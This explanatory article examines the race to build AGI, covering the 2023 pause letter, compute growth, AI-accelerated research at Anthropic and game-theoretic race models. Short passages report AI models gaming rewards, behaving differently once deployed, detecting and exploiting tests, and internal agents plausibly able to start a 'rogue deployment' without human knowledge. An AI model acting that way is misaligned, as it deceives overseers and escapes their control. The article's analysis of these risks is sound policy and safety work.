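# Racing to AGI Without a Safety-First Phase

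## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and the American government has announced that it means to beat China in AI. Critics think the people in charge are going too fast. They think developers overrate both their ability to make such systems safe and their chance of building them first, and that this will cause harm a slower approach would have prevented. Defenders reply that if a careful developer waits, a careless one will take the lead. The argument draws on computer science, economics and the history of weapons, and since 2023 it has spread from open letters to company policy and diplomacy.

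### The terms

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets a higher standard in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, requiring AI to match a human expert on basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions, arguing that human intelligence is not general either, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

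If the definition of AGI sets a low bar, AGI may already exist, as a few academics maintain, and the remaining goal of the race is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that is good at AI research can help build its successor, which can then do the same. Bengio points out that one trained model could also run as hundreds of thousands of copies working without a break.

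Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. This is hard because engineers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They reward it during training for results they like, and it learns whatever brings the reward. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A capable system may find a way to get the reward without doing the job. Or it may do the job throughout training for reasons nobody intended, then behave quite differently once deployed. This can happen because many different goals produce the same good behaviour in training. Today's leading models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes this second failure hard to catch in advance.

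A race is a competition in which finishing first brings a prize and going faster reduces safety. Both conditions are necessary, so two firms competing to sell the safest child seat are not racing in this sense. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "race to the bottom" for competition that drives everyone to gradually reduce precautions.

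A safety-first phase is a period in which developers hold capability back until they meet stated safety conditions. In the bluntest version, nobody trains a model above a certain power, usually measured by the amount of computation used in training. A gentler version, pacing, slows the growth of capability without stopping it, for instance by making a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. A third version would require developers to prove safety before each step, usually with a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

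These versions lead to different results when nobody can tell whether a system is safe. A halt or a demand for proof keeps capability where it is, possibly for a long time, while pacing lets it keep growing, but more slowly.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known proposal for a safety-first phase dates from 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make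 complying systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

The institute answered the obvious objections a few days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the precedent of biologists who halted certain experiments on recombinant DNA and then agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on rules for resuming them. It also granted that the governance reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help create the political will for them.

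Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI risk, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, and he thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Other critics thought it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions by algorithms.

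No leading company paused. A year later, the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that developers had, if anything, sped up. Governments were more active. The institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. By the time Aguirre wrote his piece, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the European law was already in draft when it appeared and the new models were alarming enough on their own.

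Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Amodei is hardly neutral, since he was running one of the laboratories that the institute wanted to pause, but this is a serious argument against a pause for alignment research. It is weaker against the institute's other aims, because auditors and regulators can establish themselves before there is anything very dangerous to inspect.

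### Three claims that can be tested apart

"Overconfident race hypothesis" is a convenient label for what the critics believe. It is not an established term, and it covers three separate claims.

One claim is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety work. Researchers can check this without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing what the newest models can do with what anyone can verify about them. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

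Another claim is that developers and governments let safety fall behind because they are overconfident, believing more strongly than the evidence warrants that they will win or that their systems are safe. Many critics add that they overestimate their rivals' progress. Bengio thinks developers can easily put too much faith in their own safety work, because the future risks are so uncertain that a group can readily convince itself that it will find a sufficient solution. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although many Americans speak as if it were. They suspect that some of these people are honestly mistaken and that others may be exaggerating the threat deliberately.

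A company that overestimates its own lead ought to feel free to slow down, while one that overestimates its rivals will feel pressure to hurry. Leaders' misjudgements therefore help explain the race only if they make those leaders hurry. A bad outcome would not prove that leaders were overconfident, because someone who knowingly accepts a one-in-ten chance of disaster may be reckless without being overconfident, even if the disaster happens.

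The remaining claim, that waiting would have avoided the harm, is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns events that did not happen. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to find and fix the fault, and if no rival who is less careful causes the same harm in the meantime.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. In particular, the practical case for a safety-first phase does not depend on developers being overconfident. If safety work has fallen behind and more time would let it catch up, then more time would help regardless of what developers believe. Overconfidence matters mainly because it affects which remedies would work.

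### Overconfidence or incentives

The main rival explanation is that developers with accurate beliefs can still have reason to race. Suppose a developer correctly estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe no matter who wins, and expects its competitor to continue either way. If it drops out, the risk stays at 10% and someone else wins. It therefore races, even though both developers would be safer if both slowed down.

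Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who make a version of this argument about states. The three warn that officials who find defeat unacceptable may tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Bengio describes the commercial version, in which the company keeps the profit while the public bears most of the risk. He compares it with fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

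Incentives explain some of what people in the industry say better than overconfidence does. Insiders told Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race might be incompatible with safety. As early as 2023, the Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories wanted a pause but felt unable to take one alone. In November 2026 Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely; Parekh (2026) relayed the story in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. These doubts do not rule out overconfidence, because the employees who worry are not necessarily the executives who decide, and someone can think the industry reckless while trusting their own firm too much.

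The explanations differ in how a developer would respond to accurate information. Given convincing proof of danger, an overconfident developer would stop, but one under competitive pressure might carry on because its rival had not stopped. Independent testing and public warnings are therefore promising remedies for overconfidence, whereas bad incentives require regulation, legal liability or an agreement among the rivals. Real cases will often involve both, because a reassuring belief is easier to hold when a fortune depends on it. Bengio mentions corporate interest and wishful thinking together.

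### The situation in December 2026

By the end of 2026 AI was speeding up its own development. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with AI assistance accounting for roughly 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separated the American companies training the most capable models, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeded six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei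 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei was urging the whole industry to slow down, but no agreement required the leading companies to slow down together.

### The main positions

Some people want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it, as a statement published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 demands. Others want rivals to slow down together, so that nobody loses ground by being careful. A third group wants to keep the lead and use it to work on safety. In 2024, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead for alignment work. A fourth group wants to move fast because it believes delay would mean missing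 out on medical breakthroughs and economic growth.

Even people who want to slow down disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible in order to negotiate one.

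## How development gets ahead of safety work

Building a capable model and checking whether it is safe are separate jobs, and a company can finish the first long before the second. Competition for customers, growth in computing power, AI that helps with AI research, and governments that want their own country to win all speed up the building. These factors put pressure on different safety checks, so a remedy for one may do little about the others.

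### Competition for customers

The company with the best model attracts customers, but it rarely leads for long. In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI took first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Google's Gemini 3 overtook it within a day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026).

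Successive leading models can also differ greatly in ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon" by timing skilled people on software tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier.

When rivals are two months apart, a company that spends two months testing may give up its whole lead. Testing is also tempting to cut because, unlike training, it doesn't make the model more capable. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days, when they had previously had months. A few days may be enough to look for known faults, but it leaves little time for outsiders to discover what a new model can do, or for the developer to fix what they find.

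Even a long test before release may come too late to prevent harm, because a company's own staff can use a new model before customers do. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, focusing on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge. METR did not claim that they had done so.

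Buyers could slow this down by preferring the safer product. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but he no longer thinks that is enough. A rule requiring outside tests before internal use would put the check where it is needed. If the rule covered every leading company, none would fall behind the others by obeying it.

### Growth in computing power

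Developers buy more chips because, for over a decade, more computation has reliably produced better models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

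The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts growth in the amount added each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total's average growth is higher because it includes the 2023 surge. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

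For safety, the number of agents that all this hardware can run may matter more than its raw computing power. That number depends on memory and how quickly chips exchange data, as well as how fast they calculate, and newer chips are better at all three. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that while computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. If a company expanded its use of agents at that rate and doubled the staff who watch them, each person would still have more than twice as much to watch as the year before. The company could use AI to monitor AI, but it would have to establish that the monitors were reliable.

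More chips also leave researchers less time to study one model before the next is trained. Results from a small model may not carry over to a much larger one, so testers may have to start again within that shorter time.

Money, electricity and chip factories all limit this growth. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. A shortage would not necessarily help safety, since safety researchers also need chips and may be the last to get them. Deliberate limits look more feasible than in most industries because few organisations own the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power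 added since 2022 has gone to the United States.

### AI that does AI research

AI companies improve their models through research, and AI can now do part of the research. The feedback loop works like this:

1. A researcher thinks of a change that might improve a model, such as a new way of training it.
2. The researcher, or an AI assistant, writes the code to try it.
3. A cluster of chips runs the experiment, often on a small model.
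4. Somebody interprets the results and decides what to keep.
5. The company uses the successful changes in its next large model.
6. The new model helps with the ideas, the code and the interpretation, and if it does so better than the old one, the next round takes less time.

People still take part in this loop. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes an extreme version in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and writes that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to in the near future.

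The experiments are an obvious bottleneck. An AI that writes code in seconds still has to wait for a cluster to run it, as O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out, and it needs electricity and clean data as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

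$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes labour four times as productive but the company's research compute (the chips that run experiments) stays the same, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. Limited compute therefore slows but doesn't stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and it slows the loop less when the company is growing.

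Human review also limits the loop. Somebody has to check that an experiment measured what it was supposed to measure, that the code does nothing unexpected, and that a change has not made the model less honest. A company can decide to review less more easily than it can get extra chips, so review may well be the first thing it cuts under competitive pressure.

#### The evidence from Anthropic

The best public evidence on the loop is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The earlier pace is the average from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks and found that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes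 models from every developer. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lorica notes that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of their evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. AI may speed up such work much more than alignment research, where it is often hard to tell whether an answer is right. If so, AI tools will help capability researchers more than they help safety researchers, and the gap between the two fields will grow.

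Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but his objection is about the chips used for experiments. He argues that as AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more chips, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below 50%, compared with METR's rough guess of 80%. His objection to the 80% is fair but less reassuring than it sounds, because on his account AI also made the extra chips worth buying.

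Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capability to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. The company wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

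Anthropic's accounts show how hard it is for outsiders to judge when a company has crossed such a line. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public statement in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said it had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they had plausibly crossed the warning threshold by then.

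METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. None of this proves bad faith. The quantity is hard to measure, and Anthropic let outsiders see the private version. But the company sets the threshold, takes the measurement and decides what the public can read.

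#### Forecasts and doubts

The METR study changed the minds of some prominent forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

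This was a sudden change. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had given mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, AI that replaces a company's programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for the same milestone ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

A simple calculation in the August update shows how such forecasts work. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected that gain to double every five months and thought AI would replace programmers when it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the replacement of programmers in May 2028. If the gain doubles every ten months instead, the date moves to early 2030.

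By November the group was using several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending staff-reported gains gave mid-2028. The group's full model, fitted to the METR estimate, gave February 2027. In August, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most rely on data from Anthropic. The forecasters also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

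If forecasts of a fast takeoff are roughly right, there may be very little time for safety work during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates AI programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. A year-long safety study could begin with one model and finish after a far more capable one had replaced it. Some in the industry expect slower progress. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

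Other people expect slower progress for several reasons, one of which is that self-reports may be unreliable. An experiment by METR found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, while Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, estimated about four times. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that rely on what staff say.

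Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks behind METR's time horizons are unrealistic, and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. A model could succeed at well-specified programming tasks and still be poor at deciding what to work on. This objection also applies in part to the 2026 estimates, because they rest on well-specified tasks too.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the recent fast pace of progress would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can quite easily expand reinforcement learning tenfold while it uses little hardware, but not once it uses much of what the company has. METR's October figures for Anthropic don't show a slowdown yet.

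Finally, some sceptics accept that research may speed up but doubt that the rest of the world will. Rendall and colleagues describe the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. That is probably true of factories and hospitals, and it may delay many of the benefits. But such delays offer less protection from a dangerous model inside an AI company, because the model could do harm without anyone having to build a factory first.

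### State backing

Governments speed up development mainly because they fear that another country will reach AGI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Such a programme could give developers public money and priority access to chips and power. Like the original project to build the atomic bomb, it would probably be secret, which would keep out most of the independent evaluators and journalists who now examine private companies. But whoever ran it could order a halt without losing customers to a competitor.

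The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on private companies to develop AI. It promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", make data centres easier to build and promote American AI abroad. It also supported research into how models work and government tests for national security risks, but did not require developers to wait for the results. Later that year the Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers, to be built with technology companies at three national laboratories. One will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

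American policy in 2026 was harder to classify. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Meanwhile, President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September companies signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord.

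The same government was urging companies on and occasionally stopping them. The June withdrawal showed that Washington can halt a product within days. But companies cannot easily plan safety work around interventions they cannot predict, and a review before release does not cover how a company uses the model internally. State backing would weaken if officials came to believe that their rivals were not racing, or if the rivals agreed to limits that each side could verify.

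### How the routes reinforce one another

A better model brings in revenue, and revenue pays for chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and faster still in early 2026. Companies use the chips to run more experiments, which eases the main bottleneck in automated research, and the research produces a better model to sell. Governments help by removing obstacles to data centres, and they give each company a patriotic reason to keep going. Because all of this depends on chips, Tadepalli favours regulation that restricts the chips used for research.

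Competition also weakens outside scrutiny of the research loop. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and withholding the information may even be good for safety if it slows rivals down. But the redactions also prevent the public from checking most of the evidence on how fast the loop is running.

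Of the four routes, automated research is the most likely to produce AGI without anyone deciding that it is safe enough. Someone has to approve a commercial release, or the budget for a larger data centre or a national programme, and although they may not ask about safety, they have an occasion to do so. Automated research can advance through many small improvements, each of which the company starts using internally as soon as it works, and none of them has to look decisive. A company could discover that it had AGI after the system had already spent weeks helping to build its successor.

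Anthropic's threshold is an attempt to create a decision point where none would arise naturally. But it depends on measuring the pace of research, and METR would not be surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as three times. Large training runs are easier to identify. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that many software improvements take effect only when a company trains an AI model with them, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. As long as that is true, someone still has to start the next training run and could refuse until the safety work is finished.

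## Why well-informed rivals still skimp on safety

If a developer refuses to start its next training run, a rival may start one instead. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models below assume that everyone understands the dangers and reasons correctly, so any skimping on safety in them comes from incentives.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that several later papers build on. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the probability that its AI works safely, and 1 − s is the probability of a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

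A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, no matter who caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the follower, because that is its chance of a safe win. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is content to stay behind as long as

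$$(1-e)s \ge s - D, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. The follower would overtake it if it chose more safety than this, and choosing less would add danger without improving its chance of winning.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If its lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The model measures the lead relative to the progress a team gives up to make its system fully safe, so if full safety would take a year, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks. The follower loses in both cases, but the leader runs the 60% risk only because the follower could otherwise overtake it.

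Enmity matters as much as the lead. If both teams regarded losing as no better than disaster, the same lead of 0.2 would leave an 80% risk, and if enmity were only 0.2, the leader could take full safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

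### Whether rivals should know how they compare

Under the same model, better information can make a race more dangerous, a result that surprised its creators. They compared teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1, and capability that varies by up to twice the amount that full safety sets a team back, the formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if everything is public.

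A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in precautions changes that chance only slightly. But once a leader learns that its rival is right behind, it knows a small cut could decide the race. The risk can be higher, though, when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, and capability varying by half as much as full safety would set a team back, the risk is 78% in that case and 67% when everything is public.

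This is awkward for anyone who wants independent evaluators to publish what they find, because a report on one company's progress also tells its rivals where they stand. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the result depends on an extreme assumption. In the original model, the team with the slightly higher score always wins. They add luck, so that a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

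$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-m(k_1-k_2)\right]}.$$

The parameter m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time. In the main simulation, making capabilities public raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it in less decisive races.

Teams that discover they are far apart can relax, while teams that discover they are close start cutting corners. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains less, and the calming effect outweighs the temptation to do so. Secrecy also prevents weak teams from learning that they have effectively lost, so they continue to take risks. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as either secrecy or openness, but it is hardly practical, since a company can't help knowing something about its own work.

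Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery and colleagues suggest that a small lead would matter more if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less if researchers don't know which algorithms will work. The growth in computing power described earlier suggests that a small lead would be fairly decisive. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, news of a rival's progress is most likely to do harm among those companies. The gap between American and Chinese developers is somewhat wider, so accurate information may do more good there.

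Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more a loser's system can contribute to the danger, the riskier the race becomes. One reason is that losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. Another is that every team has less reason to be careful when its safety depends partly on others, a temptation similar to the one countries face over carbon emissions. This version seems closer to the situation in late 2026, when several companies run powerful models internally, any of which might do damage.

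### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In these models the worst possible payoff is zero, but a real catastrophe could leave a company far worse off than if nobody had built AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies may keep developing AGI even when they can see that it is a bad bet.

Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race.

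Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe means a loss of 30 for every firm. With two equally matched firms, each expects a gain of 25 from its chance of winning and a loss of 15 from the possible catastrophe, for a net gain of 10. With four firms, the expected gain falls to 12.5 while the expected loss stays at 15, so each expects a net loss of 2.5 and would prefer that nobody build AGI. But quitting would increase a firm's expected loss to 15, because the other three would carry on and a catastrophe would still harm it.

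In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda was asked why firms would still race and answered, "Because other firms are racing." Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could also explain why racing companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds all of them removes the pressure to cut corners, so a company can sincerely want the rule out of self-interest.

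When each firm gets more money or computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether it is more dangerous also depends on the number of firms. It becomes more dangerous if there are many firms, but if there are few, they may use enough of the extra resources for safety to make it less dangerous. Restricting chips, as Tadepalli proposes, would therefore delay AGI, but in an industry with only a handful of leading companies, it might leave each with less to use for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in reducing the number of competitors and in a cautious public project, though only in some circumstances.

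#### How a shared catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker conclusion about two states, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. Call the prize V, the cost of deployment I, the probability that the AI is safe p, and the loss that each side would suffer in a catastrophe C. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

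$$\text{going first: } pV-(1-p)C-I$$

$$\text{coming second: } -(1-p)C$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves pV − I. The catastrophe has disappeared, because it hits both sides equally hard whoever deploys.

Say the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. The side that goes first expects to lose 130, and the side that comes second expects to lose 200, so going first is better by 70. If a catastrophe would cost each side 10,000, both expect to lose much more, but going first is still better by 70.

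Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In this example the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability.

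The arithmetic is right, but it compares first and second place on the same day, with the same chance of catastrophe. That comparison makes sense if a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system tomorrow, but less sense if holding back would lead the rival to hold back too, because both sides could use the time for safety research. In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on such research, but the choice between going first and coming second gives neither side a way to obtain that time.

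The risk of catastrophe also matters again if one side's AI is safer than the other's. If the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, coming second means an expected loss of 300, which makes the case for going first much stronger. If the rival's system has a 90% chance, the expected loss is only 100, and the less careful side would do better to let the rival win. A developer that correctly judges its rival to be safer would therefore sometimes step aside, even when the winner takes the whole prize.

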